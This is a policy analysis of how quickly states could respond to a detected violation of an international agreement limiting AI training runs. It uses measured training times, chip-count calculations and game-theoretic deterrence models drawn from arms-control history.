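# Responding to detected violations of an AI agreement: which responses can act in time

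## From a confirmed violation to a response that takes effect

Under an international AI agreement, states accept limits on how they develop artificial intelligence and let the other parties check that they comply. Researchers have drafted such agreements in some detail, down to the amount of computation that would need a permit. Much of their effort has gone into how inspectors or intelligence agencies might detect a hidden project. Once governments have caught a violator, they still have to choose a response, carry it out and wait for it to work, and by then the project may be a few weeks from finishing.

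### What an agreement would limit

Current AI models consist largely of numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Developers set the weights by training the model. Computers run it on examples, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. A training run is the continuous computation that repeats these steps until the developer has a new or substantially better model. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

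The work needs specialized chips, often counted in units of Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes large-scale AI computing to mean thousands of such chips working for multiple months. A developer can own the chips or rent them, sometimes across a border, from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing time in its data centers over the internet. The difference matters a great deal for enforcement because a cloud provider can cut off a customer's access.

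Developers save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume training after a breakdown without starting again. Checkpoints would work equally well after an attack. After the main run, developers train the model further, which is called post-training. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behavior that scored well. Post-training can add substantial capability in less time than the first training took. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

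The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want to halt the development of AI much smarter than people, has published the fullest draft of an agreement that states might adopt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban is strict enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B would both have broken it. Scher and colleagues estimate that they took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, respectively.

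The same draft bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Even at a generous 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip, such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap on undeclared clusters therefore creates a violation that the other parties could detect before any forbidden training has taken place. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research on algorithms, because better methods let developers get more capability from the same computation.

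A milder rule that Baker and colleagues consider would let states train large models but require that each model be tested before wide deployment for how much it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. The violation would then be deploying a model widely without this test, which may happen long after training has ended.

### Why the United States and China have no such agreement

As of December 2026, no binding agreement between the United States and China limits the training of AI models. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the White House announced regular talks between them on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what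 notice each side would give. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That understanding covers weapons and command but does not restrict AI training. Bessent also described the American lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. In the same week, while Washington was discussing common risks with Beijing, the US Commerce Department unilaterally tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies use, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026).

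Political will is the most obvious thing missing, and Scher and colleagues concede that their own proposal lacks it. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Distrust makes this reluctance harder to overcome, because a state that holds back while its rival secretly goes ahead ends up worse off than if it had never signed. Restraint is therefore rational only when each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too, as Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026).

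The tools that might supply this confidence are unfinished. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that a determined state could probably get around checks built into or attached to chips until engineers made substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programs need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picks loyal staff. Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026) that the available methods varied in maturity and still needed research and testing.

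Even perfect verification would leave one obstacle, disagreement over the terms of a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it would keep China permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten China with throttling to get a mutual deal. Trust in a deal also depends on the ability to respond to violations. A government that can detect a violation but cannot respond in time has little more reason to sign than one that cannot detect it. Wagman's proposal for a pact without trust therefore includes enforceable brakes as well as shared warning signs.

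### The parts of response time

Response time is measured from confirmation, when a government judges the evidence of a violation good enough to act on. Confirmation may come well after the first suspicion, and two governments may reach it at different times. Rules of evidence can help them reach it sooner. Baker and colleagues point out that the parties could treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal as itself a violation.

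Response time runs from confirmation to the moment when the response has its effect. It has three parts. Decision time is how long governments or a treaty body take to choose what to do. Execution time is how long they need to carry it out. Effect lag is the wait between carrying it out and any slowing or stopping of the prohibited project. Against their sum stands the time left, which is the training time still to run at confirmation. A response can stop the run only if

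decision time + execution time + effect lag < time left.

Suppose the other parties confirm on day 60 that a 90-day training run violates the agreement, so the time left is 30 days. Governments need 14 days to agree to cut the violator off from rented cloud computing, and the provider needs one more day to close the account, which ends the computation at once. The response time is 15 days, and the run stops on day 75. If governments instead spend the same 15 days agreeing on and issuing a ban on chip exports, the violator will already have the chips for this run. The effect lag then lasts until some of those chips fail or the project needs more, which could easily be after day 90. Both responses take 15 days to decide and carry out, but only the cloud cutoff passes the test.

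The parts do not always happen in sequence. Governments can decide in advance how to respond to a given finding, or move forces into place while they are still debating, and either would shorten the delay after confirmation. Safeguards tend to lengthen it. Some devices that verify how chips are used could also disable the chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such enforcement. This protects states against abuse of the ability to disable chips, but it slows the decision.

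The wording of the agreement also affects how much time is left to respond. If the 90-day run uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at a constant rate, it crosses on day 30 the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under a size limit alone, there is no completed violation to confirm before then, and at most 60 days remain. The draft also sets a lower threshold above which a run needs approval. The run crosses that threshold after about seven hours, so a rule requiring approval could in principle let the other parties act on the first day.

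Passing the test is necessary for stopping a run but does not guarantee it, because the violator controls part of the timetable. A government that knows it has been caught may add chips to finish sooner, or settle for the model it already has. By day 75 the example run has done five-sixths of its computation, and the last sixth usually improves the model less than an equal amount did early on. Post-training is even harder to stop in time. If a ten-day post-training run is confirmed halfway through, only five days remain, and the 15-day cloud cutoff that worked before would take effect ten days after the run had finished.

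### What a response is for

Stopping the run is the most demanding goal the other parties might have, and they may settle for delaying it. Suppose the violator loses its rented chips on day 75, holds a checkpoint from day 74 and needs 60 days to find other machines. It then resumes on day 135 with 16 days of work left, and finishes on day 151 instead of day 90. The value of those two months depends on how the other parties use them. They might negotiate, or prepare a stronger response that could not have taken effect by day 90.

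If training finishes anyway, the parties can still try to prevent use of the model, but they would have to act before it does whatever they fear. Running a model at scale also takes chips, so the export ban that came too late to stop the training run might still limit how many copies the violator can operate, or for how long. Preventing use is unlikely to work once the weights have spread, because copying a file is far easier than recovering every copy.

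An injured party may also want to be no worse off than if it had never signed. It can pursue this directly by suspending its own restraint and training a comparable model, but that takes at least as long as the training run. The harm from this delay depends on how quickly a lead in AI can be lost. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. On that estimate, a party with such a lead would lose half of it by pausing throughout a violator's 90-day run. This remedy is also awkward for an agreement meant to keep everyone from training dangerous models, because it requires a second forbidden run.

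A response meant to deter future violators does not have to take effect during the current run. Sanctions that hurt two years later can still deter a government considering the same violation, if it expects them and cares enough about them. The exception is breakout, an attempt to gain a decisive advantage by breaking the agreement before others can respond. A government that expects to be beyond reach by the time the penalty arrives has no reason to fear it, so a response can deter breakout only if it is fast enough to spoil the attempt.

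### The available responses and the evidence on their speed

The mildest response is consultation, in which the other parties present their evidence to the suspected state and ask for an explanation. They can also demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Sanctions restrict the violator's trade and finance, and a snapback procedure automatically restores suspended sanctions unless a body votes to stop it. Export controls cut the supply of new chips and chipmaking equipment. A government can order cloud providers under its jurisdiction to close the violator's accounts. If chips contain a remote shut-off, whoever controls it can disable them. Sabotage, often by cyberattack, damages a project's software, data or machinery. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) want states to threaten sabotage against any rival's bid for AI dominance. Military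 force can destroy a data center or its power supply. Once a model has been trained, governments can try to seize its weights, block their distribution or restrict the chips that run it.

No one has timed a response to a forbidden training run, because no state has yet broken a binding agreement of this kind. The evidence comes from neighboring fields, and each covers only part of the timing. Developers' records of training times help estimate how much time is left to respond, though they describe projects that had no need to hide or to finish before an attack. Formal models show how fast a response would have to be for the threat of it to deter a violation, under assumed payoffs. Treaties set deadlines for decisions, but governments can miss them. Past cases of cheating on arms agreements show how long governments took to act in practice, usually against programs that needed years.

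Economists have measured the effect lag of sanctions and export controls, but mostly for whole economies or industries rather than for a single data center that already has its chips. Cloud companies know how quickly they can shut out a customer, but that customer is seldom a foreign government with its own machines. Known sabotage operations and air strikes provide execution and repair times for other kinds of targets, though secrecy hides much of the preparation. Release records show how quickly a model spreads when its developer wants it to. An analyst who adds a decision time from an arms control case to an effect lag from a trade study is estimating the timing of an event that has never happened, and the error could easily exceed the 30 days in the example.

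## Measured training times: how long a violator needs

The 90-day run in the earlier example is close to what developers of large language models have reported. Emberson (2024) collected training times for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, in *The length of time spent training notable models is growing*, and Epoch AI has since extended the table to July 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 95 days, Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B for 89 days, and xAI trained Grok 3 for 90 days. Training Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about nine times as much as Llama, but almost the same time, because xAI used far more computing power.

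Smaller runs are not reliably shorter. Four runs in Epoch AI's table used between 2.7 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a few times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. ByteDance's run took 21 days, Amazon's 48, LG's 133, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi 180. An estimate of length based only on size could therefore have been wrong by a factor of eight.

Frontier training runs got longer for a while. Among 38 language models released after 2020 that ranked among the five largest of their time, Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90 percent interval 1.3 to 1.5). That growth is hard to see in the later entries. If GPT-4's 95 days had grown at this rate, a comparable run would have lasted about 180 days by February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3 after training it for half that time. One possible reason is competition to release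 products, which may keep runs short, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

### Is there a longest sensible run?

Epoch AI also argues that very long runs stop paying. Imagine a developer who has to release a model by a fixed date T and can choose the starting date S. An early start gives more days of training, but a late start gives better chips and better algorithms, and the developer is stuck with whatever was available at the start. If a dollar's worth of training improves at a continuous yearly rate g, the developer wants to maximize

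(T − S) × e^(gS),

and the maximum comes where T − S = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35 times a year, and that algorithms improve enough each year to cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Then g = ln 1.35 + ln 3, or about 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years. This is the 8.6 months that Epoch AI reports, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the 1.4-times trend, frontier runs would reach this length around May 2027.

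*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a paper from a spring 2023 mentorship program between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tests an earlier version of the model against 95 training runs and concludes that developers mostly do not think this way. The average run used a chip design that was 2.54 years out of date and gave about half the speed per dollar then available. Developers who were delaying their runs to get better chips would be unlikely to use such old ones. Better chips also arrive in jumps every year or two, so a delay of a few months usually gains nothing, and a company that buys chips can keep using them after the run. Researchers connected with the open-source group EleutherAI said that they did not plan around hardware progress because they could not predict it.

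The limits themselves looked plausible in the same test. The longest run in that data lasted six months, which exceeded only the 5.4-month limit from the strictest version of the model. That version assumed that budgets would keep rising. Epoch AI left this assumption out of its later estimate because developers can add newly bought chips during a run. Epoch AI's table lists two runs of about nine and ten months, DreamerV3 and OpenAI Five, but both produced game-playing systems, not language models. So the record supports a rough ceiling somewhat better than it supports the theory behind it.

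A violator has even less reason than a company to follow the theory. It may pay a great deal extra to finish before anyone can react, or train for much longer than 8.6 months if it has a small cluster and believes nobody will find it. An agreement that worked would lengthen the best run. If it froze research on algorithms while chips kept improving at 1.35 times a year, 1/g would rise to about 40 months. A government that cannot buy better chips next year also gains nothing by waiting for them. The commercial ceiling is therefore of little use for planning a response, and the number of chips is more informative.

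### Working out the time from the chips

The calculation is simple:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved).

An H100's top speed is 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual reference. Its useful speed in a large cluster is lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At about 40 percent of top speed, an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. GPT-4's training run provides a check on that percentage. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI puts the run at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These figures imply that each chip did about 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a third of its top speed.

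The table applies the formula to the draft agreement's limit, to GPT-4, and to a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026. The last row corresponds to the largest known AI data center, an Anthropic and Amazon site with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s.

| H100 chips | 10²⁴ FLOP (draft limit) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
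|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 104 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 20 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 61 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 6 days | 145 days |
| 700,000 | 1 hour | 21 hours | 21 days |

The figures are rough because they depend on the arithmetic used and the share of peak speed the chips reach. Scher and colleagues get two years, not five, for 16 chips and 10²⁴ FLOP, because they assume 50 percent of peak speed and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast as 16-bit. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume only 15 to 35 percent for the first stage of training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Across this range of assumptions, 1,000 chips could take 12 to 78 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The times in the bottom row are probably too short, since they assume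 that a single job uses every chip on the site and that coordinating the chips causes no slowdown.

Still, the choice of cluster affects training time far more than the assumptions do, and the same violation can take anywhere from an hour to five years. A violator who wants secrecy has reason to use the smaller clusters in the upper rows. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips therefore seems a reasonable case to plan for, and it would leave the other parties at most about a month to respond after the run began.

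A state that no longer cares about secrecy can use its declared data centers, so the lower rows apply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that keeping the world's AI chips makes breakout too fast. If states decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They would keep the chips because people want to go on using existing AI models, and they rely on verification and the will to enforce the agreement to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

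Seven hours is enough time to break the rule, but a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP by the methods of 2025 would be less capable than several that anyone can already download, and it is hard to see how it could give its owner a decisive advantage. If gaining such an advantage takes a run larger than Grok 4's, a violator with 100,000 chips needs about five months or more. The other parties would then have time for responses that are too slow to stop the small run but could still prevent the decisive advantage that the agreement was meant to prevent.

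Two trends reduce this margin, and the first is growing chip supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months as of October 2026. At that rate, a cluster bought nine months later with the same share of a quarter's chips would finish a given training run in half the time, unless the agreement restricted chip sales.

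Better methods can also shorten training. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, a small AI developer, trained a model that predicts unseen text and code as well as the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, using about 50 times fewer FLOP. Magic used roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the computation of GPT-3's first training. At the speed in the table, 1,000 H100s would finish that run in a little over four days, and the 16 that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored would take nine months. A run of this size would still need approval, but it would fall below the threshold for an outright ban.

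### Starting from an existing model

A violator can skip most of the first stage of training by starting with an existing model and going straight to reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage. Their overall capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also relays a warning from Anthropic that limiting only the first stage would push developers toward reinforcement learning.

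The draft agreement has a separate, lower limit for this case, which would ban any post-training above 10²³ FLOP on models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models from before mid-2025 that had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Many have openly released weights, so a violator would not need to steal them.

Post-training at that limit uses a tenth of the computation but would take more than a tenth of the time, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. The model spends much of the process generating attempts, and chips achieve a smaller share of their top speed when they generate text than when they adjust weights. Denain and Wu assume a share of 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, which shows that outsiders know this share only roughly. With 1,000 chips at H100 speed, the first range gives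 6 to 23 days for 10²³ FLOP and the second gives 12 to 117 days. With 10,000 chips, even the lowest share, 1 percent, gives less than 12 days.

Measured times for post-training would be better than these calculations, but Epoch AI's table leaves out models that developers fine-tuned from earlier ones. The closest entries are two game-playing systems trained largely by reinforcement learning. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, for 44 days with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, for 296 days with somewhat less compute. Both date from 2019 and neither started from a language model, so they are weak evidence of how long a violator would need today. However, they show that reinforcement learning can take months when it has to wait for simulated games or other slow tasks.

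The shortest plausible training time matters most for a response. A violator with an open-weight model, 10,000 chips and efficient methods could exceed the post-training limit in a weekend. It might well train for longer, because the limit has no technical significance and further training may bring further gains, but the other parties could not count on that.

### Why the end of a run is a blurred deadline

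Each checkpoint is already a working model that the violator can test, copy and train further. Using the end of the run as the deadline, as this report has so far, simplifies the arithmetic but leaves this out.

Magic's results suggest that a violator who loses its chips a tenth of the way through a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could still have a model that predicts code almost as well as the one it wanted. The company trained a series of models with 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP and measured their error in predicting private code. The errors were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte, so the last tenfold increase in computation reduced the error by only 4 percent.

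This comparison makes the checkpoint look slightly better than it is. Magic's smaller models came from complete runs, whereas a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run is usually less refined, because developers tend to adjust the weights in smaller steps toward the end. A violator with some chips left could run a short version of that final phase from the checkpoint. Small differences in prediction error can also accompany larger differences in capability. Even so, stopping a run at 90 percent probably denies the violator much less than the missing 10 percent would suggest, and a response in the first few days is far more useful than one just before the end.

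The planned end date of a training run can also change. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* quotes EleutherAI researchers who believed that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing the hardware partway through, and that developers sometimes adopt a new method mid-run. A government that learned the scheduled end date from a spy in the project could therefore still be wrong about when training would finish.

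Developing a model also takes computing time beyond the final training run. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on the final training of their models, including post-training, with their total spending on computing for research and development. The final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI and, among Chinese companies, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. If a violator divided its computing in similar proportions and did everything on one cluster, a 29-day final run would be part of a project lasting roughly 130 to 300 days.

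The draft agreement's approval rule covers large experiments as well as final training runs, so a secret program might commit its first confirmable violation months before its final run starts. The other parties would then have more time to respond if they found the project early. But a violator might need fewer experiments if it copied methods that others had already tested. Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the frontier save on experiments in this way. MiniMax's figures fit the idea and Z.ai's do not, but three companies are too few to show which is typical.

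A response that stops only the training run also gains less time if other research and development continues. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he called this delay "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, put the same delay into a forecasting model. Dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later in the model, because research and development would continue during the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

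A forecast of this kind depends on many guesses, including how much AI systems will speed up research, but the reasoning also applies to a violator. If the other parties interrupt one training job and leave the researchers with their chips, the researchers can keep running experiments to improve their methods and may recover much of the lost time. Taking away all of the project's computing power would stop those experiments too. The same six-week interruption could therefore set a violator back by a few days or by most of the six weeks, depending on what else the response shut down.

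### What the public record cannot show about a secret run

Developers chose to publish some of these training times, and outsiders worked out the rest. Even for frontier language models, Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of training limits had estimates of both computation and duration for only 19 of 42. The student test of the theory began with 746 training runs but could use only 95, mostly because the other entries lacked a training time. Runs that failed or produced unreleased models are likely to be missing from the record entirely.

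A secret run could take more or less time than the published ones. The violator might spread its chips over several sites to avoid attention, as Google and OpenAI did for other reasons when they trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. Slow connections between the sites would lengthen the run, and inspectors who found one site could not safely calculate the speed of the whole project from the chips there. But a government could shorten the run by requisitioning chips that a company would have kept for paying customers, and it may have efficient methods that nobody outside has seen.

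The starting point of a training run may be the hardest thing to learn from outside. Suppose inspectors confirm that a hidden site has 1,000 H100s and is training a model toward 10²⁴ FLOP. They can calculate that the whole run takes about 29 days, but the time left could be anything from a few hours to four weeks unless they also know when the run began and whether it started from an existing model.

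## Strategic theory and game models: how fast a response must be

Even if governments cannot stop a hidden training run in time, they can try to deter cheating. The deadline for a response then depends on how much a violator could gain before the others respond, and on how much their response would harm it. Strategists studied this problem for nuclear weapons decades before anyone proposed limits on AI training.

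### What a violator has to fear

Verification deters cheating by posing a credible threat of discovery, according to a study published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. But Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that a government that expects discovery may still cheat unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gain. Those consequences could come from world opinion, from the political reaction of the injured country, from military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, or from measures that go further.

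Iklé's *After Detection* (1961) took up the question again when a nuclear test ban was under discussion. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts that Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public forgets quickly. He thought political and economic sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. Restoration had a different weakness, which Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even": a violator who escaped detection would gain an advantage, while one who was caught would merely return to the old competition.

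Iklé therefore put more faith in measures beyond restoration, such as a military buildup that could leave the violator worse off in the long run. These would deter only if the injured country was visibly ready to pay for them and risk a faster arms race. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) studied four historical cases in *Securing Compliance with Arms Control Agreements*, and none of the violations was deterred. This gives some reason for pessimism about that readiness.

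### Resuming development as a response

In an AI agreement, the closest thing to restoration is for the injured country to resume its own development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how quickly it would have to do so. In the paper's scenario, two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to stop improving their most capable models while continuing safety research. If the leader discovers that the follower is secretly improving its models, it resumes its own development without trying to stop the follower.

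This response can work even if the follower's current training run finishes. The leader only has to restart before the follower draws level, so the condition is

detection delay + implementation delay < catch-up time.

Detection delay runs from the start of the secret advance to its discovery. Implementation delay runs from discovery to the restart, so it corresponds to response time. Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The condition also holds if the agreed pause ends before the follower can catch up, because the leader will then restart on schedule and still be ahead, even if it has discovered nothing.

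Slow detection leaves less time to respond. If catch-up takes 12 months and the leader discovers the violation after six, the leader has six months left to decide and restart. If catch-up takes 8.61 months, discovery at six months leaves 2.61 months, and if catch-up takes 5.74 months, discovery comes too late.

### Why a pause shortens the time to respond

Those three catch-up times are Gan's figures for a follower that starts cheating at the beginning of a pause, after one year, and after two years. The leader's and follower's measured capabilities don't change between those dates, but the computing power available to a secret program does.

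A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Suppose the follower's own research adds 1 unit of capability a month, and learning from the leader's methods adds another 3.9. Its total speed is 4.9 units a month, so a six-month lag is a gap of 29.4 units. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it. If learning closes the same share of the remaining gap each month, here 3.9 ÷ 29.4 or about 13 percent, the follower catches up in

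ln(1 + 3.9) ÷ 0.133 ≈ 12 months.

A six-month lead thus gives the leader a year, because the follower has to do the last part of the work largely by itself.

Chips keep arriving during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after a year can add 2 units a month through its own research. Replacing 3.9 with 3.9 ÷ 2 in the logarithm gives a catch-up time of about 8 months. The full model, in which more capable AI also speeds up research, gives the 8.61 months.

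Inspectors who judged safety by comparing the two countries' best models would miss this change. They would also need to detect violations sooner as the pause went on. A ten-month delay in detection is short enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the same delay would give the follower time to overtake the leader.

The starting figure of 12 months is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the follower's rate of learning to fit. This fitting also produced the estimate that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader, which nobody has measured. The effect of new chips depends less on the exact numbers, because any growth in the follower's research capacity shortens catch-up time in the model. An agreement that also froze the supply of chips would therefore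 remove that source of pressure.

### How much monitoring would deter

Whether the follower cheats depends on the payoffs. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for an open race, 3.2 for breaking out when the other does not respond in time, and 0.6 for standing still while the other advances.

These numbers come from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and developing costs 0.8. Therefore

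- cooperation = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- breakout = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- race = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

A country that cheats takes a gamble. Let q be the chance that its rival discovers the advance in time and resumes development. Cheating does not pay if

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which requires q to be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent.

Monitoring has to provide this 32 percent chance within the response window, which is catch-up time minus implementation delay. Gan assumes that inspectors who have not yet found a secret program are equally likely to find it in any month. At an average of m findings a month, the chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 percent when mw = 0.383. A 12-month window therefore requires an m of 0.032, or one finding in about 31 months. Halving the window doubles the required rate.

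Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and monitoring reduces that advantage by 27m. Neither country will therefore agree to an m above 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556, or about one finding every 18 months. Even at this limit, monitoring deters only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring | Better than a race (1.0)? |
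|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | no |

The table assumes that the leader restarts at the moment of discovery. In that case, catch-up time falls to the critical window at month 18.9, after which both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If the restart takes one month, they would cooperate only until month 14.8, and if it takes two, only until month 10.9. Each month of response time shortens the agreement by about four months, because catch-up time shrinks by only about a quarter of a month each month around these dates.

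The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on response time. With 12 months of catch-up time and a critical window of 6.89 months, the two countries could not sustain the agreement even on its first day if restarting took longer than about five months. A three-month restart, roughly as long as one of the frontier training runs in Epoch AI's table, would end cooperation at about month 7. How much of a training run should count as delay is debatable, since the follower has to train its models too, but a leader that had dispersed its staff or given its chips to other users would need more than a day to restart.

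Cheaper monitoring lets the countries cooperate for much longer. At half the cost, they can cooperate until month 31.8 with an immediate restart, or month 25.4 with a two-month delay. At twice the cost, they cannot begin cooperating. Faster growth in computing power shortens the period. If computing power doubled every three months, the last date for cooperation would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The AI Futures Project proposal that prompted the calculation calls for a five-year pause between the United States and China, which is much longer than any of these periods.

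An agreement can also last longer if it is worth more to its members. Gan considers a promise, checked by inspectors, that both countries will do equal amounts of safety research. In simulations, this reduces the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the 10 percent risk in the game raises the payoff for cooperation to 2.6. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation can last until month 25.5, even though the follower catches up just as quickly.

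### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

In this model, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter the follower from attempting a breakout, because losing 1.5 about a third of the time cancels out gaining 0.7 the rest of the time. If the follower tried anyway, it would still have a 68 percent chance of succeeding before the leader responded.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens an action with penalties that outweigh its benefits, from deterrence by denial, which makes the action unlikely to succeed (*The Eroding Balance of Terror*, Foreign Affairs, 2018). Gan's threshold is for deterrence by punishment. To reduce a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent in a 12-month window, inspectors would need a monthly rate of ln(10) ÷ 12, or 0.19, which is six times the rate that deters by punishment. The cost to each country would be 5.2, more than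 three times what it gains from cooperation. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would accept, a breakout at the start of the pause would have a 51 percent chance of success.

So a government that wants to be reasonably sure of preventing a dangerous AI model cannot rely on this threshold, because the rival's leaders might not share Gan's view of their interests or might miscalculate. The game model also treats governments as indifferent to risk. A leader who likes taking risks, or who overestimates how well the secret program is hidden, might go ahead at odds that would deter others.

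Resuming development does not itself stop the violator from finishing. Under Gan's assumed risks, it raises the chance of a catastrophe from 20 percent to 40 percent. The leader still prefers to resume because its payoff is 1.0 in a race and 0.6 if it waits. This trade is reasonable for a country that mainly fears losing a competition, but less reasonable for one that signed the agreement because it feared the technology.

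### When the rivals are nearly equal

The main example gives the leader a generous amount of time because the follower depends so heavily on the leader's methods. A follower with more chips of its own would catch up sooner from the same distance behind. One that had as much computing power as the leader and learned nothing from it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

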